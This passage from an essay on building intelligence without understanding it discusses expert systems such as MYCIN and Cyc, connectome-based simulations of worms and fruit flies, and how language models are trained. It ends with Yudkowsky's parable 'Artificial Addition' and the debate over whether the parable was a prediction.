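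A doctor could type WHY in reply to a question, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. But the rules did not contain the medical reasoning behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford report from 1981, points out that justifying a rule requires a deeper model of the disease. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but no record that the drug stains growing teeth.

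MYCIN still performed well. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists rated its treatment recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, slightly more often than those of the best Stanford doctor in the comparison. Hospitals never adopted it for routine use.

### Interviewing a specialist

Feigenbaum called the person who obtained the rules a knowledge engineer. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how MYCIN's makers worked, describes the interviews. The engineer and the specialist first had to agree on what the important things in the field were and how they were related. This was the hardest part, partly because the words that specialists use with beginners are often too crude for solving real problems. After that, they repeated a cycle:

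1. The specialist said which rules to add or change, and the engineer changed them.
2. The engineer ran old cases again and discussed any new mistakes with the specialist.
3. The specialist tried new cases until the program got one wrong, and the cycle began again.

Specialists had particular trouble with the certainty factors. In one example, the user enters a rule that an anaerobic, gram-negative rod found in the blood is probably *Bacteroides* if it entered the body through the gut. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. Specialists often wanted to look at similar rules before choosing a number, so they could compare the strength of the evidence. MYCIN's makers had expected specialists to be able to write each rule in isolation, without learning how the program would combine it with the rest, but found that they often could not.

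The example shows why it matters. The new rule repeats all three conditions of the earlier *Bacteroides* rule. If both apply with full certainty, the result is

$$0.6 + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.96$$

The stain, the shape and the response to oxygen have now counted twice. The user presumably meant that all the evidence together was worth 0.9. Later software warned about this kind of overlap.

The specialists' numbers also did not behave like probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that MYCIN's makers first considered Bayes's theorem, then rejected a purely probabilistic reading. One difficulty was that a specialist might say that some evidence supported a diagnosis with a weight of 0.7, but deny that it also counted against the diagnosis with a weight of 0.3.

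### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Feigenbaum thought that most of what specialists knew was good guesses and good practice, which textbooks didn't contain. He wrote that this knowledge stayed private because specialists were *unable* to describe it, and that a specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing." But Feigenbaum believed that a patient interviewer could uncover it by taking the specialist through many specific cases.

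His example was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist and extracted 55 rules. When the program followed these rules to a wrong diagnosis, their gaps and contradictions became obvious, which sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist's interpretation about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match. Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

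PUFF also shows why acquiring knowledge became the bottleneck. Its builders took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and kept the program that chained rules together. They could reuse that program in any field, but each new field required new interviews. Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck problem of applied AI. This is a rare case of AI researchers themselves naming a failure of self-report as their main obstacle, which is close to the fourth premise of the self-knowledge argument.

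Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought the problem was worse than Feigenbaum had suggested. In a 1984 lecture, published as *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), he said that no more than about ten expert systems were earning money. His laboratory had found that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. PUFF's success may therefore have depended on its unusually manageable task, since an instrument had already turned the patient's breathing into a short list of numbers.

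Michie proposed instead that experts supply examples and a program work out the rules. He pointed out that a master craftsman teaches an apprentice mostly in this way, with a carefully ordered series of cases. He also had a commercial interest, as a director of a company that sold such software.

### Soybean diseases: stated rules against learned rules

The best-known test of this alternative, published in 1980, concerned soybean diseases in Illinois. Michalski and Chilausky compared rules stated by plant pathologists with rules that a program had induced from diagnosed cases (*Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, reprinted 1999).

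Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the stated rules worked. The pathologists divided the signs of each disease into important ones, which together received a weight of 0.8, and confirming ones, which received 0.2. For powdery mildew, the important signs were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper surface of the leaf and an outbreak in August or September. Dry weather and normal or higher temperatures were confirming signs. If a field showed all the important signs but only one of the two confirming signs, its score was

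$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

In the same field, downy mildew scored 0.79. The program listed every disease that scored above a minimum and within 0.2 of the top score, so it would list both diseases.

The other program learned its own rules by looking for combinations of signs that covered cases of one disease and excluded cases of the others. If no single combination covered a disease, the program joined several with "or". It learned from 290 cases, and the researchers then tested both sets of rules on 340 others.

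| | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but often failed to put it first. The program had learned from pathologists' diagnoses, so experts could evidently recognise diseases more reliably than their stated rules could. The learned rules did well with the same kind of case records, so missing information in the records does not explain the gap.

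The design cannot show how good the stated rules might have become with more feedback. Michie describes an earlier trial by the same group that gives some idea. On 376 test cases, the rules of the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time and the learned rules more than 99%. Jacobsen then revised his rules with the help of a computer and reached 93%, so part of the original gap came from a lack of practice at writing rules for a machine. He still preferred the learned rules and adopted them as his reference material.

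The program still relied on human insight. Experts had helped to choose which signs to record and had diagnosed the cases. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, concede that no rule can be better than the terms available for stating it. They were replying to a critic, B. P. Bloomfield, who gave the example of a program that must recognise points on a diagonal line, where the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equal. The program produces a clumsy rule if nobody gives it a way to express that two numbers are equal. Experts are better at naming relevant features than at stating whole rules, although they often include some features that make no difference. Similarly, the home renters in Morris's experiments could report which attributes mattered to them more reliably than they could report their whole method of choosing.

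The exact percentages also call for some caution. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) includes a note by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules from the public data. That data differed from the original and contained contradictions, such as 144 plants recorded as fallen over despite having normal stems. Edwards also found an expert rule that linked a root disease to low rainfall, although all ten cases of the disease in the public data had occurred in wet conditions. If the rule was written down incorrectly, this mismatch is not evidence about what the expert knew.

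The soybean results support the claim that experts cannot fully describe their own skill. But they also count against the necessity claim, because the program matched the experts' diagnoses without an account of how the experts made them.

### Three explanations of the bottleneck

Polanyi would have recognised Feigenbaum's problem as one of tacit knowledge, which he thought was more than a set of rules that people had failed to notice in themselves. He gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into a series of curves. For a given lean, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. An engineer might still use it in a robot bicycle, so a person's tacit knowledge need not prevent someone else from building a machine that does the same task.

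In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further and argued that experts do not follow rules at all. Beginners do, but with experience they come to recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before, and respond without working anything out. An expert who has to state rules for an interviewer goes back to those he learned as a beginner, so a program that follows them performs like a beginner. If the Dreyfuses are right, specialists could not state the rules behind their expertise because there were none.

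In an experiment the Dreyfuses describe, the international chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read aloud about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still did better than his opponent, a slightly weaker master. This suggests that fast play needs little deliberate calculation, but one player is not much evidence, and chess at a normal pace involves a lot of calculation.

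The soybean study limits the Dreyfuses' argument without refuting it. Explicit rules reproduced nearly all of the experts' diagnoses, so a program can do an expert's job by following rules even if the expert does not. But this does not show that the pathologists had been using those rules. The first premise of the self-knowledge argument can also still be true, because the brain may recognise similar situations by following a procedure, even if that procedure is nothing like the rules in MYCIN.

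The anthropologist Diana Forsythe traced part of the problem to the interviewers. From the mid-1980s she did fieldwork among knowledge engineers, who spoke of "extracting" knowledge as if it were a substance stored in an expert's head. They usually interviewed one expert and seldom watched people at work. Her paper *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) connects this habit to how the engineers saw their own jobs. They tended to count only building systems as work, leaving out the meetings and messages that took up much of their day. They applied the same narrow idea of work when they studied experts, and Forsythe thought their programs failed in real settings because the knowledge in them was incomplete.

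Even a specialist with perfect self-knowledge could not fully describe expertise that depends on other people. A hospital doctor may rely on a nurse who notices that a patient looks worse, or on a colleague who knows which laboratory results to distrust. An interviewer who asks only how the doctor makes a diagnosis will probably miss what the nurse and the colleague know. Humphrys's doubt about locating intelligence in one person's head applies here on a small scale.

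In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy objects that Forsythe concentrated too narrowly on the engineers. Roy argues that any formal system for writing down knowledge commits its users to certain kinds of object and certain ways of reasoning, and so biases what they record. This is a reasonable point about MYCIN, whose makers admitted that its simple rule format sometimes did not fit the many aspects of a medical decision. But van Melle reports that some experts thought putting their knowledge into rules had made their own decisions more consistent. As with the robot at MIT, trying to build the machine gave people some of the self-understanding they had lacked.

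### XCON and the problem of common sense

Within about a decade of Michie's lecture, companies were running hundreds of expert systems. The most famous was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began in 1978 for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered each machine as a combination of parts, and the sales staff often left out a cable or chose components that did not fit together. XCON checked the orders and added whatever was missing. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and Digital estimated that it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

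XCON's task suited the method. Engineers had designed the parts and documented how they fitted together, so much of the knowledge was already in words. Mistakes also showed up when someone tried to assemble the computer. Even so, the rules grew into the thousands, and Digital needed a permanent staff to revise them as its products changed.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared actual projects with the publicity and concluded that expectations had become unrealistic. Stuart Dreyfus was harsher. In a remark that Mitchell quotes, he said that claiming narrow successes were steps towards general intelligence was like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

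Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed in situations their builders had not anticipated. Douglas Lenat, another Stanford researcher, gave the example of a program for skin diseases that would diagnose measles in a rusty car. Mitchell attributes this brittleness to the programs' lack of the common sense that experts used unconsciously. A dermatologist, for example, would not think to mention that her patients are people. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) found the same weakness in systems trained on large amounts of data, so writing rules by hand was not the only cause. Self-driving cars, its main example, have improved a great deal since then.

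In 1984 Lenat started Cyc to write down the missing knowledge, which encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Cyc's staff entered statements in a formal language, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once and that people who die stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of rules and other statements. By common estimates, the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

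Cyc found some paying customers, and its defenders value its ability to show each step of its reasoning. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining it with language models to make the models more trustworthy. But Cyc never came to learn mostly by reading, as Lenat had hoped, and most AI researchers regard it as a failure. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI.

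Cyc's difficulties were only partly due to limits in self-knowledge. Anyone can confirm that a person cannot be in two places at once, so the fact is not tacit the way a cyclist's balance is. The staff had to think of millions of such facts, most of which seem too obvious to mention, and the program had to find the few relevant to each question. Von Neumann had noticed a similar problem in 1948 with defining a triangle. Each new kind of triangle was easy to add, but the definition kept growing. Language models later acquired much of this everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone having to list it.

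## The worm whose nervous system is fully mapped

Unlike the builders of expert systems, who relied on what specialists could put into words, anatomists can describe a nervous system by examining it directly. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a wiring diagram, now called a connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve cell through the images. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, connected in much the same way in every animal.

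The first map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier researchers had filled it by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of others. Biologists have since improved the map. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most mature of all connectomes. The worm is therefore a good test of whether a physical description is enough to build a working copy of a nervous system.

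So far nobody has built a working simulation of the whole worm. OpenWorm, an open-source project, has been trying since 2011. Its volunteers made a soft virtual body that wriggles convincingly when programmers supply the muscle contractions, but its simulated neurons have not reproduced the living worm's behaviour by themselves. In 2014 one contributor connected a simplified simulation of the worm's wiring to a Lego robot, which backed away from obstacles. News reports described it as a worm's brain in a robot's body, though the contributor himself had chosen how the worm's muscle signals would turn the wheels.

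More recent models have a narrower scope. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. When left undisturbed, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours crawling forwards, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm's network.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

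Even with McCulloch and Pitts' simplified neurons, a diagram of the connections does not show whether a neuron computes "and" or "or", because that depends on its threshold. A map of real neurons leaves out much more. Most signals pass between them at synapses, junctions where one cell releases a chemical that affects the next. The map shows where the synapses are, but often not whether they excite or inhibit. For example, the worm's neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a different kind of signal. The map also does not show how strong a connection is, though researchers often estimate this by counting synapses.

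Connections also change as animals learn, and some chemicals strengthen certain circuits and weaken others, so a hungry animal and a well-fed one can respond differently with the same wiring. Finally, neurons can signal without synapses by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with a matching receptor. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a simulation study from September 2026, states that its model leaves these signals out.

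### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light would activate a single neuron and active neurons would glow. In 113 immobilised worms, they stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

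In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. About 11% of these effects were inhibitory. The test was strict, and many other pairs gave results too variable to classify, so 6% is a minimum.

The researchers then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, inferred from gene activity whether it was exciting or inhibiting, and let signals travel along every path. To compare the predictions with the measurements, they used a standard score:

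$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the measured response of a pair, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the response predicted from the wiring, and *ȳ* is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0, even after the researchers rescaled them to fit as well as possible.

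The wiring did contain some information. Neuron pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. When the researchers chose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted their data, without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals were carried by neuropeptides, chemicals that can pass between neurons without synapses. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, and the wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, stimulating one neuron affected the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate without synapses. One neuron, RID, strongly affected three types of cell that it has no direct connection to.

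The engineered worms were unhealthy and crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed, and mistaken assumptions in the simulation could explain part of the mismatch. But many directly connected neurons had no reliable effect on each other, and that discrepancy does not depend on the simulation.

### The fruit fly's brain

In 2024 a large collaboration completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through the microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes.

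Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map into a simulation. Each neuron has a voltage *v*, which changes according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

*V*<sub>rest</sub> is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is recent input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to *V*<sub>rest</sub>. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. It then raises *g* in each neuron it excites, or lowers it in each neuron it inhibits, by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. The researchers adjusted only the 0.275 figure and took the other values from the map, earlier experiments and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

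The model did well even though it treated all neurons as identical. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e, which scientists had thought made food attractive, would discourage feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

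The researchers could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct, but many were easy. In one experiment, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron to see which made a fly extend its mouthparts. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 had any effect, so someone who always guessed "no effect" would have been right about 92. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

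The model's mistakes involved some of the omissions that mattered in the worm. It failed for a neuron that probably depends on neuropeptides. It also failed for neurons that act by inhibiting others, because nothing in the model is active until someone stimulates it. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" rather than a twin of the living brain.

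Other researchers use training to fill in what the map leaves out. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the connections of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it on a visual task to set the unknown values. The network's activity resembled recordings from real flies. This method works best when researchers already know what a circuit is for.

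### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating.

The 91% matches the score of Shiu's brain model, which had no body. It is not a measurement of how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what the company had built. It had joined Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

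1. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

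The brain model chooses between a few actions but does not work out how to perform them. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The company called the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative", as it had little influence on what the fly did. The fly could not learn. In its technical account, Eon also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

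An essay published later that month, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that a simple script could have replaced the brain by making the simulated fly groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and walk otherwise. The video would have looked much the same. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them.

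Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically even though worms have no legs, so realistic walking is poor evidence that the brain in such a system is accurate. Shiu's team had tested its brain model against shuffled wiring, but Eon published no such comparison for the virtual fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

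Better maps have since appeared, including one of a male fly that covers both the brain and the nerve cord and has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In September 2026 hobbyists used it in programs that appeared to play video games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined these programs in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that most did not connect sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits. The program that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song, made little use of visual input and could not play other songs. Mineault wrote that getting the whole loop between sensation and movement to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem.

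### A chip with a perfect wiring diagram

If biologists filled in everything the maps omit, they could run an accurate simulation but might still not understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017) investigated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, mapped its 3,510 switching transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

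Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for instance), saves the result and moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal any of this. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour.

| Experiment | What they found | What engineers know |
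|---|---|---|
| Disable each transistor in turn and see whether a game still starts | 1,560 transistors were essential to all three games, and 186 to just one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they do simple jobs such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few seemed to respond to particular levels of brightness | The ones they examined do not directly control brightness |
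| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real connections, but one false one and one missing | Two parts of the decoder work independently; the missing connection exists |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip calculates |

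The first experiment is the easiest to misread. A transistor that helps add numbers can be essential to one game and not to another because the games use addition differently while starting up. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about chips might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Damage to a brain region can mislead researchers in the same way.

The wiring diagram did not explain the chip either. A program that sorted the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the transistors are all physically the same. Jonas and Kording had a complete physical description of the chip and could record or alter any part of it, but these methods did not give them an algorithmic understanding of it.

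Their study does not prove that such understanding is out of reach. They acknowledged that they had applied the methods naively, that brains differ greatly from processors, and that the damage experiments would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. They also pointed out that anyone who suspected the chip contained an adder could have searched for one.

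Some neuroscientists now read connectomes in this way. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) began with ideas about how vision works and looked for matching circuits in the fly. He used the connections of six types of neuron to predict that they help detect the orientation of edges. Other scientists can test this by recording from the neurons. Shiu's simulation also helped explain why certain sensory neurons in the fly's antennae barely activate a neuron that triggers grooming, even though they connect to it directly. The researchers found three inhibitory neurons in the model that could be blocking the signal, and when they silenced these in the model, the signal got through. They had not yet tested this explanation in living flies.

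### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. An emulated human brain would be an AI, and its makers might not know what procedures it follows. Building one would therefore count against the necessity claim, at least if the claim requires algorithmic understanding. Emulation might even be the only practical way to build such a mind if, as von Neumann suspected, parts of a brain have no description simpler than their own wiring.

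Andregg presents emulation as an alternative to the "opaque AI systems" that large companies build. An emulated person would be opaque too, unless someone also worked out how the brain works. But its makers could repeat experiments on the emulated brain exactly, as Shiu's team did with the fly, so they might come to understand the brain after copying it.

Even copying takes some understanding of the parts. The people who reconstructed the 6502 chip needed to know how a transistor works, because their photographs did not show 1,018 of the chip's transistors. They worked out where these must be from the rest of the circuit. Neurons are much more varied than transistors. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, scientists will probably need years of recordings from individual cells before they can emulate a fly.

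One commenter on the essay was more optimistic, arguing that large brains may tolerate a rough copy because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their weights. Another replied that brains may tolerate small, unrelated errors but not the same error everywhere. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes signalling throughout the brain and has an enormous effect on the mind. An emulation that ignored neuropeptides would also make the same error everywhere. It is uncertain how much this would matter in larger brains, where Randi and colleagues suggest that signals that drift between cells may be less effective than in a worm.

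Larger brains also take far more work to map. Mineault says correcting the first version of the fly map took 33 person-years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, so at the same rate, correcting its map would take more than 16,000 person-years. Better software should greatly reduce this. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, whereas researchers cited by MIT's McGovern Institute expected mapping one to take another 10 to 15 years.

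The poor results with worms and flies are evidence that current maps leave out too much. Copying a mind without understanding it may still be possible, since nobody has yet tried it with a map that includes the strength of every connection, the signals that bypass synapses and the ways cells change.

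## Language models: capable systems whose makers cannot say how they work

Emulation would let people copy a mind without understanding it. They could also get a mind they don't understand by teaching it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought a quicker method was desirable.

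Turing reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer could therefore write something like a child's mind, which ought to be much simpler, and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He didn't expect the programmer to know how a real child's mind works. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Evolution works the same way, but Turing expected the experimenter to be faster, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

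The teacher could rely partly on rewards and punishments, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. But Turing saw that they convey very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. So the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

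Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict some of the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing published this two years after von Neumann's lecture in Pasadena, so teaching a machine, the main alternative to describing one's own mind, is nearly as old as AI research.

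### How training works

A language model is a trained network that predicts text. Its training starts with random weights and a very large collection of writing, and repeats these steps:

1. The training program takes a passage and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the passage is "She filled the kettle and put it on the", and the next word in the original is "stove".
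2. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Some layers, called attention layers, move information between positions, so that the numbers for the last "the" can come to reflect the earlier "kettle". Other layers transform the numbers at each position separately.
3. From the final numbers, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
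4. The training program compares this forecast with the actual next word. If the network gave "stove" a probability *p*, the error, called the loss, is

$$L = -\ln p$$

   A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

5. The program works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. This calculation is called backpropagation.
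6. It then moves every weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If *η* is 0.01 and raising a weight of 1.2 would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5, the new weight is 1.205. One step has almost no effect, but developers repeat the process over trillions of words.

Engineers can train a language model without explaining how a reader knows that kettles go on stoves. They choose the layout of the network, the training text and how far to adjust the weights at each step, and they use calculus to work out the direction. The network is trained to predict the next word in the text, and the right answer is whatever word the writer used. To predict it well, the network has to learn grammar, many facts and sometimes skills such as arithmetic, which it needs for the number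 that follows "36 + 59 =".

Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on problems whose answers a program can check, and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These people only have to choose the better answer, even if they can't say why it is better, just as Polanyi's witnesses could recognise a face without being able to describe it.

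Developers understand the training procedure well, and the file of weights gives them a complete physical description of the resulting model. But they mostly don't know what algorithms the weights carry out. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that its developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

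Language models have become capable even though their makers cannot say how they work. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) mentions their medals at international mathematics competitions and their help with open research problems, and the AI model that settled the Erdős problem went further. If the necessity claim means that builders must understand how people do these things, language models are the strongest evidence against it.

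### A world that cannot explain addition

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which predates today's language models, is a parable about people who try to build what they don't understand. They have evolved the ability to count and add sheep, but they don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators look up sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to a hundred, and display an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Philosophers argue that the calculators only simulate addition, and the best experts think it will take at least a century to build a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

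Everyone in this world has a theory about what has gone wrong, and many have a plan. One person, in a parody of Pugh's remark about the brain, says that if human arithmetic were simple enough to put in a computer, people couldn't count high enough to build computers. Another has calculated that computers will match the brain's power between 4:00 and 4:30 a.m. on 27 April 2031.

The real solution is to write the numbers as rows of digits aligned on the right, then add each column, carrying a one whenever a column reaches ten. Anyone who knows this rule and the sums of single digits can build a machine that adds numbers of any length. Nobody in the parable looks for such a rule, because nobody realises that the mystery comes from their own ignorance and not from arithmetic. Yudkowsky concludes that when ignorance is the basic problem, "clever strategies for bypassing your ignorance lead to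 shooting yourself in the foot".

Yudkowsky's story is a short and very persuasive version of the self-knowledge argument. People can do something without knowing how, every attempt to build it fails, and it becomes trivial once somebody works out the procedure. But the story is persuasive largely because it uses addition, which has a short and complete rule. If Yudkowsky had used von Neumann's example of seeing that two shapes are alike, his readers could not have supplied the procedure the characters lacked.

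Several of the plans that the parable mocks have close counterparts in AI:

| Plan in the parable | What happened in AI |
|---|---|
| Have experts type in enough facts | Cyc's staff tried this, with little success |
| Let the machine learn from examples, or from text on the Web | Language models learn this way |
| Train a neural network without knowing how it does the task | Language models are networks of this kind |
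| Wait for more powerful computers | Faster chips were one reason why neural networks began to succeed |
| Scan a whole brain and simulate it | Nobody has yet made a simulation that reproduces a living animal's behaviour |

Yudkowsky was right about the plan to type in facts, and the plan to scan a brain remains untested. He was wrong about the plans that produced today's most capable systems.

### Was the parable a prediction?

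*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post about large language models (LLMs) on the forum LessWrong, tries to work out where the parable went wrong. It first explains why the reasoning had looked sound. Text conveys mathematical facts indirectly, and a list of sums does not state the rule behind them. To find the rule, a machine would have to generalise from examples. People can already do this, so it seems easier for them to find the rule and program it in. Addition is also simpler than language, so someone who can't program a machine to add has little hope of programming one to understand English.

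The post argues that the analogy fails because language and generalisation are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic. Teaching a machine English would be an absurdly indirect way to make it add, but it is already part of the work of making it intelligent. The post guesses that Yudkowsky thought intelligence had a simple core, less complicated than language, from which all the other abilities would follow. It treats the success of language models as evidence against such a core, though not as proof.

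One reader replied that the parable was about removing confusion, not about whether anyone could build such systems. Building a language model that adds correctly does not teach its makers what addition is. The reader pointed out that natural selection had already produced intelligent people without understanding anything, so another such example proves little.

The reply is right about part of the parable. Yudkowsky did want researchers to look for the missing insight, and a working network does not supply it. But he also wrote that the clever ideas never work, and "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Both claims are about whether the machines will work, and language models contradict them. When forum members later reread a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on the same theme, one objected, in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, that "You can build things you don't understand",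 and that people routinely did so in machine learning. Another forum user gave the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who built balloons that flew while believing that smoke, rather than heat, lifted them.

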